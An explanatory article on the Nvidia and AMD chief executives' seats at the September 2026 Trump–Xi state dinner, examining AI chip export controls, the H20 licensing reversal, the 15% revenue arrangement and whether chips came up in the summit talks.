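# The Nvidia and AMD chief executives at the White House state dinner for Xi Jinping, September 2026

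## AI chips, export controls and the two companies' access to China

On 24 September 2026 President Donald Trump gave a state dinner at the White House for Xi Jinping, the president of China. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and Lisa Su, who runs AMD, sat with their spouses at the two leaders' table, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026). Both companies design processors that train and run AI models, and the US government restricts the sale of their best ones to China. Neither government mentioned those restrictions in its account of what the visit had achieved. Huang and Su have a commercial interest in looser rules, so the seating raises the question of whether their access to the president has coincided with any change in policy.

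### Huang, Su and their companies

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has been its chief executive since. He began his career as a microprocessor designer at AMD, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*. Nvidia is now much larger than AMD. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than double its revenue in the same quarter a year earlier.

Su has led AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) since 2014. The company took in $34.6 billion in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K/A* (2026). Only part of that came from AI chips, as AMD also sells processors for personal computers, game consoles and ordinary servers. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with enough AI chips to draw six gigawatts of power. Nvidia counts AMD among its main competitors in AI chips, alongside Intel and the Chinese company Huawei, but the two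 chief executives at the dinner wanted much the same thing from Washington.

### What the chips do, and why Washington restricts them

Running an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can be done at the same time. A conventional processor handles only a few streams of instructions at once, while an AI chip does thousands of calculations in parallel, and data centres connect many such chips. AI chips are usually descended from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that draw images in video games. They are used both for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and for inference, in which the finished model answers its users. A chip that is mediocre for training can still be good for inference, which often depends less on raw arithmetic than on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Much of the difficulty over exports to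 China has come from this difference between training and inference.

The official reason for the restrictions is military. The Commerce Department announced the first broad controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), saying that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. Selling only to civilian buyers does not resolve the concern, because Chinese policy deliberately turns commercial technology to military use, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains, and because Washington also wants to keep its general lead in AI.

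The export controls of 2022 and 2023 also had a commercial aim. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, they were meant to deny China advanced AI chips and the means to make substitutes, while letting American companies keep selling it less advanced ones. Nvidia and AMD could therefore sell some chips to China from the start, and they have had good reason to care how advanced those chips could be.

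Supporters of looser controls argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and fund American research. Nvidia adds that its absence from China helps its competitors attract programmers and then challenge it in other markets. Opponents answer that the chips fill a gap that Chinese manufacturers cannot yet fill themselves. The two sides disagree largely about whether American sales would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The Congressional Research Service points out that Beijing already pursues that goal and shuts out foreign suppliers as its own companies improve. This weakens the argument that sales keep Chinese developers dependent, though Chinese companies may still prefer Nvidia's products for years.

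### How a control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president power over the export of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods and decides on applications to export them. The law also covers many goods made abroad, so Nvidia cannot avoid it by having its chips made in Taiwan.

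For AI chips BIS sets technical limits. Nvidia lists four measures in a filing of May 2026:

- total processing performance, or how much arithmetic the chip can do;
- performance density, which relates that power to the size of the chip;
- interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with others;
- memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads and writes its memory.

Companies can generally sell chips within the limits to ordinary Chinese customers without special permission, but they need an export licence from BIS for chips that exceed them. BIS may refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions.

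Export licensing decisions depend heavily on the review policy BIS applies. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can justify an exception, and some lawyers describe this as a ban in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). "Case-by-case" review has no such presumption. The administration can therefore open or close a market without changing the technical thresholds, as it did for the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, after Trump authorised its sale in December 2025.

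BIS can also require a licence for a particular product by notifying a company directly, without first publishing a rule. It did this to Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, some weeks before the first broad controls appeared. The public sees little of what happens after that. BIS has not issued its annual public reports on trade with China since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because officials can impose a restriction by letter and lift it by licence, chief executives have good reason to meet them. This discretion also makes it hard for outsiders to establish why officials changed their minds.

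Nvidia and AMD need the consent of both the American and Chinese governments to sell AI chips in China. Even if a friendly White House grants an export licence, the Chinese government can still tell companies not to buy, hold up the goods at the border or open an investigation into the seller.

### The first rules and the chips built to fit them

Before 2022 the US government mostly restricted particular Chinese buyers, above all Huawei. The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. They put advanced AI chips on the export control list, required licences for goods going into Chinese supercomputers and restricted the machines that China needed to make advanced chips itself. Nvidia could no longer sell its two leading AI chips at the time, the A100 and the H100, to ordinary Chinese customers.

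Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The slower connection matters more in a large cluster than in a single machine, but the Chinese company DeepSeek was still able to use the H800 for its language model. In October 2023, BIS began assessing chips by total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls too.

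Nvidia announced a new design, the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory. AMD had its own chip for China, the MI308. According to the Congressional Research Service, both companies designed products to fall just below the thresholds. The policy encouraged such designs, even if they can be called evasion, because it aimed to preserve sales of weaker chips. But whether a chip was weaker depended on the task. The Reuters article *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* explained that the H20 was slower than Nvidia's other chips at training but competitive with some of them at inference. Inference was fast becoming the larger part of the market.

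### The stop of April 2025 and the reversal in July

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. On 15 April the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. The government said it was concerned that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, which were the features that had made the H20 worth buying. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favoured the restriction, argued that the harm had probably already begun, because the Chinese internet company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

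Because of the stop, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). It had still sold $4.6 billion worth of the chip that quarter. The News International puts the lost sales at a further $2.5 billion. AMD warned in its *Form 8-K* (2025) of a charge of up to about $800 million, and later booked roughly that amount.

Goodwill with the administration had not protected Nvidia from the restriction. On the same Monday that officials told the company the restriction was indefinite, it announced plans to build as much as $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States, the kind of investment the administration was asking for.

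Washington reversed the policy three months later. Huang met Trump there in July, and Nvidia then announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of the licences. AMD also prepared to resume sales of the MI308. The timing suggests that Huang's appeal had some effect, but Washington might have allowed the H20 sales without it, for the sake of the trade talks it was holding with China in the same weeks. In July BIS also dropped its new licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies, and the Financial Times reported that the administration was holding back other controls during the tariff talks.

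The events in August were closer together. Transport Topics' *Nvidia, AMD Agree to 15% Chip Revenue Share With US*, citing the Financial Times, reports that BIS began issuing the H20 licences on 8 August, two days after Huang met Trump again. But the government had already promised the licences, so the second meeting can at most explain their timing and the 15% revenue share attached to them.

### The 15% arrangement

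On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips to China, as the Associated Press reported in *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025). According to Trump's account, carried by The Public's Radio, Huang asked him in person to ease the restrictions, and Trump wanted something for the country in return, "because I'm giving you a release". Trump first asked for 20% and, by this account, settled the terms directly with Huang.

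Suppose AMD sells $100 million worth of MI308 chips to a Chinese internet company. AMD first obtains a BIS licence covering that customer. If Beijing raises no objection, the customer pays $100 million, of which AMD keeps $85 million and the US government receives $15 million. The government's share comes out of revenue rather than profit. If the chips cost $50 million to produce (AMD's gross margin across all its products was 50% in 2025), the payment cuts AMD's gross profit on the sale by 30%, from $50 million to $35 million, which is still far better than writing off the chips.

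The 15% arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The day after Trump's announcement, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out whether the arrangement was legal and how it would work, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation to require it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned that any such request might expose it to lawsuits. In early 2026, AMD still reported that there was no regulation. The 15% is best seen as a political understanding that never became a rule, and the worked sale above shows how it was supposed to operate.

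Some former officials objected more to the principle of charging for permission to export than to the amount. The United States had previously refused to bargain with China over US export controls, on the ground that national security was not for sale. Once the government had set a price for exporting one restricted chip, companies had reason to ask how much it would charge for the next.

Beijing also moved to block sales of Nvidia's chips. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20 in July, and by mid-August the authorities were urging companies to avoid it. In September they in effect blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The same month, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them degraded products. Nvidia had degraded the products to comply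 with American law.

Nvidia made about $60 million in revenue under its H20 licences. If the government collected its 15% share, it received about $9 million. AMD did somewhat better. It began shipping the MI308 in the last quarter of 2025 and reversed about $360 million of its earlier charge. The policy reversal that Huang had sought in Washington recovered very little of a Nvidia business that had brought in $4.6 billion in a single quarter. In May 2026, Nvidia was still telling investors that it could not offer China's data centres a competitive product that both governments would approve.

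## The state dinner of 24 September 2026

At the state dinner, Huang and Su shared a table with the presidents of the United States and China, the two countries whose consent they need to sell AI chips in China. The ministers who handle trade for each side were elsewhere in the room. Reporters established who came and who sat with the leaders, but learned very little about what anyone said over the meal.

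### How the names came out

Huang was named first, on 15 September, when a source told Reuters that he would attend (AsiaOne, *Nvidia CEO to attend Trump dinner for Xi, source says*, 2026). Trump's press team did not immediately respond to a question about his attendance. Two days later, ABC News' *OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs to attend Trump-Xi state dinner* (2026) cited sources saying that both Huang and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would attend. On 18 September, Gold's *AI titans to attend Xi White House dinner* (2026), published by the news site Semafor, confirmed that Altman would attend and reported talk of a separate White House meeting with the heads of AI companies.

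On 23 September, the day Xi landed near Washington, Altus (2026) reported in the Fox Business article *Tech giant CEO announces she will attend Trump-Xi state dinner* that Su herself had announced she would attend. The article's summary mentioned "AI and semiconductor tensions", but this was Fox Business's description of the occasion, not Su's explanation for attending.

More names emerged on the day of the dinner. Ana Swanson and Lauren Hirsch of the New York Times got part of the guest list from a Trump administration official who declined to be named, and Su's name from a former official and other people familiar with the invitations. Their report also ran in The Straits Times as *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026). The White House then released the full list, which ABC News had online at 8:20 that evening in *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026).

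None of this shows who first proposed inviting the two executives. Reuters' source might have worked for the White House, Nvidia or neither, and an executive can ask for an invitation.

### The guest list

The Salina Post, a Kansas news site, reproduces the Associated Press's full guest list in *Trump's state dinner for Xi menu and list of who was invited* (2026). The list has 134 names, including the two presidents and their wives. Thirty-five are business leaders and 16 are Chinese officials. Another 33 are American officials, members of Congress or Supreme Court justices, and seven are relatives of the Trumps. The list also includes three Fox News hosts, the president of New York University and the finance director of Trump's 2024 campaign. Nearly all the other guests came as somebody's spouse or partner.

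The 35 divide by industry as follows. The count is based on the posts given on the list and excludes people who came as another guest's companion.

| Industry | Guests | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and payments | 11 | Goldman Sachs (two), JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, BlackRock, Blackstone, Susquehanna, Altimeter, New York Stock Exchange, Visa, Mastercard |
| Technology other than chips | 10 | OpenAI (two), Google (two), Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Dell, Zoom |
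| Chips | 4 | Nvidia, AMD, Micron, Qualcomm |
| Aerospace and defence | 3 | Boeing, Lockheed Martin, GE Aerospace |
| Cars | 2 | Tesla (Elon Musk, who also runs SpaceX), General Motors |
| Other | 5 | ExxonMobil, Pfizer, Las Vegas Sands, LVMH, Paramount Skydance |

Most of the press called the list tech-heavy, and technology supplied 15 of the 35 people on it, counting Musk. But there were nearly three times as many financiers as chip executives. Of the four chip companies, Micron mainly makes memory and Qualcomm is best known for phone processors, so only Nvidia and AMD are major sellers of AI chips. Several of the other technology guests are their customers and buy those chips in very large numbers.

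No Chinese company, and so no potential Chinese customer of Nvidia or AMD, appears on the published guest list. Swanson and Hirsch reported that several senior executives of Chinese companies had come to Washington shortly before the summit, and that it was unclear whether they had invitations to the dinner. The Chinese guests were officials, including some who matter a great deal to a foreign chip company: He Lifeng, the vice premier; Wang Wentao, the commerce minister; and Zheng Shanjie, who heads the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The American guests included Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department issues export licences, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. The two chief executives were thus in the East Room with most of the officials who handle chip sales, if they wanted to raise the subject.

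### The leaders' table

The News International gives the most detailed account of the seating. It lists ten people, going anticlockwise: Trump, Melania Trump, Musk, Su and her husband Daniel Lin, Huang and his wife Lori, Tim Cook of Apple, Xi's wife Peng Liyuan, and Xi. Vice President JD Vance and his wife sat elsewhere, and according to the newspaper, so did every minister on either side.

Shenzhen TV reporters 万 and 曾 (2026) named the same four executives and two spouses in *白宫国宴主桌都有谁？*. The Hong Kong news site 星島頭條 also put Su next to Musk in its profile of her, *習特會︱國宴獲安排坐主家席「半導體女王」蘇姿丰帶領AMD絕地翻身 原來是黃仁勳遠親* (2026).

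If the couples sat in the order given, neither Huang nor Su sat beside either president. Su was between Musk and her husband. Huang was between his wife and Su's husband, directly across from Trump. Both were four places from Xi. At a table of ten, that is close enough to join a general conversation but too far to speak privately, and any conversation with Xi would presumably have gone through an interpreter. Cook and Musk had better seats, next to the leaders' wives.

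### Toasts and entertainment

The Associated Press journalist Weissert (2026) gives the fullest first-hand report in *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass and a long list*. The guests ate squash soup, sea bass and a vanilla dessert off red china from Ronald Reagan's presidency. Altman signed autographs on his way in. Huang wore a tuxedo instead of his usual black leather jacket.

Trump said in his toast that he and Xi represented different systems but that "we've never gotten along better". He then said he was going off script and invited everyone to see the ballroom he is building on the South Lawn, which was a year from completion. He said the guests could walk around the site after the entertainment and would be the first to set foot on it. He also gave Xi a statue of an eagle, and Xi gave him nothing in public in return. In his own toast, Xi compared Trump's promise to make America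 great again with China's aim of national rejuvenation, and said the two goals "can surely be mutually reinforcing".

The passages Weissert quotes from the toasts contain nothing about chips, export controls or any company. The two leaders had discussed Taiwan, trade and artificial intelligence in their working meetings earlier in the visit.

### Whether anyone discussed chip sales

None of these accounts records Huang or Su discussing chip sales that evening with Trump, Xi or any Chinese official.

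The News International gives no evidence for the line beneath its headline, which says that AI safety and chip trade "dominated the table talk". Its reporter quotes nobody who was at the table and cites no source for any conversation there. The only exchange she describes is between Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, neither of whom sat with the leaders. She reports only that they were seen chatting, then contrasts their public positions on AI safety. On chips, she recalls what the H20 restriction cost Nvidia in 2025. She also mentions that Musk has raised the idea of the two countries reviewing tests of each other's AI models, but not when or where he did so. The line about table talk looks like an inference from the seating plan and should not count as evidence of what anyone said.

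The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the subject never came up. Reporters can't hear ten people talking over dinner the way they can hear a toast, and Weissert notes that a legal fight over press access to the White House was going on during the visit. It would be a little surprising if four business leaders ate with both presidents and nobody mentioned business.

Trump and Su have described earlier meetings of this kind, but neither they nor Huang has given a comparable account of the September dinner. In August 2025 Trump told reporters that Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions and that they had settled on 15%. After an earlier visit to the White House, Su said on television that "a big topic of conversation" there was how to make sure that American AI leads the world, according to Fox Business' *Tech titan says Trump administration 'really proactive' on keeping American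 AI leadership*.

Both executives could reach senior officials without the dinner. Huang had met Trump twice in the summer of 2025, when the H20 was at stake. Su had met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the Great Hall of the People in Beijing in May 2026, a few days after Trump's visit there, and had promised to expand AMD's operations in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lisa Su meets China's vice premier during China visit*. A photograph in The Korea Times' *AMD chief to visit Korea next month* (2026) shows her back in the East Room on 29 September, five days after the dinner, while Trump met the heads of AI companies. Any of these meetings would have been a better occasion than a banquet to ask a president or a vice premier to change a licensing decision.

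### What an invitation can show

The White House chose the guests and presumably the seats, so the seating is better evidence of what Trump's staff wanted than of what Huang and Su wanted. Even so, the staff could have had several reasons for it.

The suspicion that the two chief executives came to lobby for sales is based on a real interest. *Trump-Xi state dinner* (2026), an explainer that ChinaTechNews.com reposted from the Indian newspaper Mint, called the chip dispute "another reason the dinner matters" and noted that decisions in Washington directly affect Nvidia's access to China. This shows a motive, but not that anyone made a request. The motive also predates the dinner, since Huang had the same interest in looser rules in April 2025, when the government stopped Nvidia's H20 sales, and in July, when it relented.

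The rest of the guest list counts against lobbying as a general explanation. Pfizer, Visa and ExxonMobil do not sell AI chips, and some guests came from industries that wanted less trade with China. Swanson and Hirsch reported that trade groups for the major carmakers, suppliers and dealers had written to Trump a week before the dinner urging him to keep Chinese carmakers out of the American market, although he had repeatedly welcomed the idea of Chinese companies building cars in the United States. Mary Barra of General Motors still attended, so a place on the list did not mean that Trump agreed with the guest's industry.

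The seating at the leaders' table is harder to dismiss, because the White House had 35 business leaders to choose from and two of the four it seated there were chip executives. But a planner who wanted famous companies, or companies with large interests in China, could have chosen the same four people without thinking about export licences. All four companies are among the best known in America, and all had a lot at stake in relations with Beijing. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes nearly half the cars the company sells worldwide, according to The News International, and Apple's supply chain runs through China.

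Weissert's report suggests that the executives were there for display. He describes a president who loves giving parties and was trying to outdo the dinner Xi had given him in Beijing in May. Musk and Cook attended that dinner, as did Huang, according to Reuters. Trump has called his unfinished ballroom the "Great Hall of the United States" and suggested that it could rival the Great Hall of the People, where Xi had entertained him. Before the White House dinner he boasted that it was a "very tough ticket", that thousands of people wanted to come and that he had had to turn friends away. In 2015, however, when Barack Obama was preparing to receive Xi, Trump told a rally that the Chinese should get McDonald's and then go back to negotiating. Unlike lobbying, display explains the presence of the bankers and the aerospace companies as well as that of Huang and Su.

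Comparing the seating with that at another state dinner could help show whether the chip executives sat at Xi's table because of their companies' business in China. Reuters noted that by mid-September Trump had given only one other state dinner in his second term, for King Charles and Queen Camilla. Sales to China were not at issue there, so if chip executives had equally good seats, their places at Xi's table would need no special explanation. Their companies' China business would look more important if the White House brought them to the top table only for Xi.

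Before the dinner, much of the reporting connected the technology guests with AI safety. Reuters mentioned "growing public alarm about the potential danger posed by AI" when reporting Huang's attendance, and noted that Nvidia supplies the companies developing it. Gold wrote that worries about AI safety were hanging over the visit. AI safety explains Altman's presence better than that of Huang or Su, whose companies make the hardware. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has called for stricter safety rules, did not attend, and nobody has reported whether the White House invited him. If it did not, AI safety is very unlikely to have been the basis for the guest list.

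The seating could also have been a signal to Beijing. None of these reporters argued that outright, though The News International came close when it remarked that the chipmakers sat closer to the leaders than the politicians did. Such a signal could have had opposite meanings. Putting Nvidia and AMD in front of Xi might have hinted that better chips were available for the right concession, or it might have reminded him of what China cannot yet make. The first meaning is hard to reconcile with what American officials told reporters before the visit, that they did not expect to trade export controls for rare earths. Evidence that Beijing took it either way would have to come from the Chinese side, such as an official's remark or a change in how Chinese authorities treated American chips. The Shenzhen TV report shows that the head table interested Chinese journalists, since it is entirely about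 who sat there and who else came, but it draws no conclusion about chips.

Courtesy may explain the executives' attendance more than any of this does. A state dinner is among the highest honours a president can offer a foreign leader, and a chief executive whose sales depend on licences from that president's government has little to gain by declining. No reporter made this argument either, but it requires the fewest assumptions. If it is right, people would have come whether or not they expected anything in return, and the long and varied guest list is consistent with that. The most useful evidence against it would be an executive in a similar position who refused and faced no penalty afterwards.

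These explanations can all be true. Trump may have wanted a display while Huang hoped for sales and Su thought it unwise to decline. Whether the executives had influence depends on whether anything followed, and five days before the dinner Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, was sceptical that anything would. Writing for The Next Web, she pointed out that Huang and Cook had also been on the Beijing trip in May, that the two governments had signed nothing on AI there, and that Greer had said afterwards that chip export controls never came up. The chips Washington had since licensed for China were still hardly being shipped. Her argument is a good reason not to expect much from a dinner invitation. It is weaker as evidence that access never works, because the obstacle by then was largely Chinese customs, over which Trump's guests had no influence.

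A favourable licensing decision soon after the dinner would not by itself show that the executives' access had influenced it, because the dinner, like Huang's meeting with Trump in July 2025, coincided with trade talks. Separating the effect of access from that of the talks would require knowing who asked for the executives' seats, or an account from someone at the table of what the executives requested, followed by a matching decision that the talks did not already explain.

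## Export controls in the September 2026 talks

Although Huang and Su sat with both presidents, chip export controls do not seem to have been a main point of dispute between the two governments that week. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, said so on 27 September, according to summaries of its article by the Chinese news site Guancha and the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held preparatory talks, Trump and Xi spoke to each other, and each government then published a list of results. Neither list mentions chips, and a senior American official has said that the negotiators did not discuss the most advanced ones. Outsiders know much less about what the presidents said to each other, so the evidence does not establish that export controls were off the agenda.

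### Greer's statement

Greer, the US trade representative, told CNBC on 25 September, the day after the dinner, that conversations about the chips were "not really happening in these negotiations". Reuters' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026) also quotes him calling the chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and "the way we stay ahead in the race for superintelligence, or AI".

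According to Reuters, Greer was referring to a small quantity of high-end American chips that need export licences. These include the products Huang and Su would most like to sell in China. His remark did not cover other export controls, such as those on chipmaking machines and the blacklists of Chinese companies.

The South China Morning Post seems to have understood Greer more broadly. In Newtalk's summary, he excluded every export control that concerns national security, while in Guancha's he said the two sides had not discussed export controls at all. The words Reuters quotes support only the narrow version. Newtalk's version may come from another part of the interview, but it would be hard to apply. Washington gives a national security reason for nearly every chip control, so the exclusion could cover all of them or only those that American officials preferred not to discuss.

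"Not really happening" also does not mean that nobody raised the controls. Greer could have described the talks this way even if a Chinese negotiator had complained about the controls and an American had declined to respond.

The design of the trade talks left little room for chips. Greer said the two countries had agreed to shield certain goods from future tariff disputes: agricultural products and medical devices going to China, and consumer goods and other "non-sensitive" items going to the United States. The Board of Trade, a joint body that Trump and Xi set up in May, also deals only with non-sensitive goods, which by definition exclude AI chips that need an export licence.

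### The talks between Bessent and He

Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September, four days before the dinner. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, reported for Semafor that the preparatory talks covered trade and AI, and that Bessent said the officials were picking up where they had "left off in Beijing". On AI, Bessent focused on creating a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Newtalk reports that Greer said neither side raised export controls in the AI discussion. If so, Chinese officials agreed to the channel without asking for chips in return, at least in that meeting.

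Greer's claim reached a Taiwanese website through a Hong Kong newspaper. He had a reason to make it, because members of Congress who want tighter controls would have attacked any sign that the administration was bargaining over them. Neither summary includes a Chinese official confirming or denying his claim. Still, the two governments did announce the channel, and neither attached a condition about chips.

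The only export restrictions Bessent and He discussed were China's. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors and guided weapons, and requires licences to export them. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that magnet shipments to the United States had dropped to 512 tonnes in August, 20% less than in July and 13% less than a year earlier, so critical minerals were a subject of the talks from the start. Washington pressed Beijing to let out more of its controlled goods, but according to Greer, Beijing did not press for more exports of the best American chips.

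### What Trump and Xi said to each other

Greer was speaking about the trade negotiations, so his statement does not establish what the presidents discussed. His denial after the Beijing summit in May had covered the meeting itself.

*Trump-Xi meeting light on substance* (Talcott and Mueller, 2026) reported that few details had emerged hours after Trump and Xi met at the White House on the morning of 24 September. The White House later said that the two had discussed North Korea, Russia and Iran, and that Trump had urged Xi to increase China's output of refined petroleum. It did not explain what they had said about North Korea.

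The closest thing to a remark about chips comes from the Chinese side. According to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. Guancha interpreted this as a reference to American pressure on Chinese technology. That interpretation is reasonable because export controls are the main way the United States guards against China in AI. But Xi named no chip, company or rule, and Trump could easily have left the remark unanswered. When the couples met for tea the next day, Xi praised "mutually beneficial outcomes" in trade, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026).

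Kok and Lim (2026) wrote in *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win*, an analysis for The Straits Times, that in its public statements after the meeting, the United States had not raised the prospect of easing semiconductor controls. This rules out an announced concession, but not a private request from Xi or a private answer from Trump.

Trump and Xi could have discussed chips briefly without either government's account mentioning it. According to a Newtalk headline, Trump confirmed that the two had talked about Taiwan, though not for long, yet none of the eight results that China published mentions the island.

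### The two published accounts

The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September. About four and a half hours later, on the afternoon of 26 September in Beijing, the state news agency published China's list of eight points. The list also appeared on the foreign ministry's website. The two governments did not issue a joint text. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes the American document in detail, and the table compares its account with the Chinese list on trade and technology.

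| Subject | White House fact sheet, as Yonhap reports it | China's eight points |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | An artificial intelligence dialogue, with the next session in November; a channel for incidents |
| Tariffs | Better treatment for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction | A reciprocal "$30 billion" tariff reduction |
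| Trade truce | No mention; Bessent announced the extension separately | An extension of the results of the 2025 trade talks in Kuala Lumpur |
| Rare earths | Continuing work on American concerns about shortages | No mention |
| Chip export controls | No mention | No mention |

The two governments' accounts of the AI discussions differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The Chinese text uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence throughout. Neither government has explained what the new arrangements will do in practice. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

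Beijing's other points concern the overall relationship, support for each other's international summits, Iran, the wartime alliance against Japan, drug enforcement and two pandas on loan to Atlanta's zoo. China had room to list the pandas and would probably have listed an agreement on chips, so the omission is good evidence that there was none. It is only weak evidence that China did not ask for one, because the eight points cover what the two sides agreed on and would not include a Chinese demand that Trump had refused.

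The White House reported more freely on the talks. Its fact sheet included an unresolved American complaint about rare earths, a request about petroleum, and China's plan to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. It could also have included a request from Trump that Xi let Chinese companies buy the AI chips Washington had already licensed, but it contains no such request. Making one would have been the most useful thing Trump could do for Huang at the summit, because by September the main obstacle to those sales was in China.

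The South China Morning Post reported on Sunday 27 September that neither government had mentioned export controls. That report covers only the trade results published up to then, and Greer had promised more details on Monday.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), David Sacks, a fellow for Asia studies who shares his name with a technology investor in Trump's circle, was more critical. He suggested that the visit might have set "a new low for substance" and found no headway on regulating AI. The summit produced nothing on many hard subjects, including chips, so the absence of chips looks less deliberate than it does in an article about Huang and Su.

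### The export control inside the truce

The results of the talks affected one American export control, though neither government advertised it. Trump and Xi had agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, with both countries suspending tariffs and export restrictions that had been escalating for months. Among other steps, the United States delayed a rule against affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies by a year, until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

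A Reuters report in BusinessWorld cites an estimate that the rule would have added 20,000 Chinese companies to the roughly 1,300 already under American export restrictions. Bessent said openly that Washington was suspending the rule "in return for" China's suspension of its licensing regime for rare earths.

In September 2026 Bessent and He extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Kok and Lim wrote that China had reportedly wanted it to last until the end of Trump's term in 2029, and the Singaporean scholar Hoo Tiang Boon expected Beijing to be disappointed. Neither government stated in its list whether the delay to the affiliates rule also continues. It probably does, because the Chinese text makes no exception when it extends the results of the Kuala Lumpur talks, where negotiators prepared the Busan terms.

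If so, "export controls were off the agenda" is wrong as a general statement, because the negotiators renewed a bargain in which an American export control was one of the main items. They left alone the narrower rules on advanced chips. For Nvidia and AMD, a longer suspension of the affiliates rule may spare some of their Chinese customers from the blacklist, but it does not let those customers buy better chips.

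### Beijing's confidence in its own chips

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the South China Morning Post that the silence was particularly unusual because the subject had come up so often under President Joe Biden. He thinks the biggest change is that Beijing has become more confident in its own chip development. He said the October 2022 controls may have caught China by surprise, but it has since made real progress in building a domestic supply chain for advanced semiconductors. If Beijing expects to replace American chips, it has less reason to use its bargaining power on them.

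This is consistent with Chinese suppliers' growing share of their home market, which the research firm TrendForce expects to reach nearly 80% of AI servers in 2026. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) gave a similar explanation for the silence in May, and added that American controls help Beijing by forcing Chinese companies to work with domestic suppliers. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also pointed to reduced urgency in Beijing.

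However, market share is an imperfect measure of confidence. Chinese chipmakers are gaining customers partly because both governments keep foreign competitors out, which can let a company win even with an inferior product. Beijing may be willing to use worse chips for some years in order to have its own, even if it doesn't believe they are good enough yet.

Chan's explanation also works better for chips than for the machines that make them. China can stop asking for Nvidia's products once it has substitutes, but making those substitutes takes advanced equipment, which Washington also restricts. Growing confidence should make Beijing care less about the restrictions on chips and, if anything, more about those on equipment. Guancha's article ends with an earlier statement by Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, who accused Washington of maliciously blockading China's semiconductor industry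 and coercing other countries to join in. Beijing still objected to the controls, even if it had stopped making other agreements depend on them.

### The comparison with May 2024

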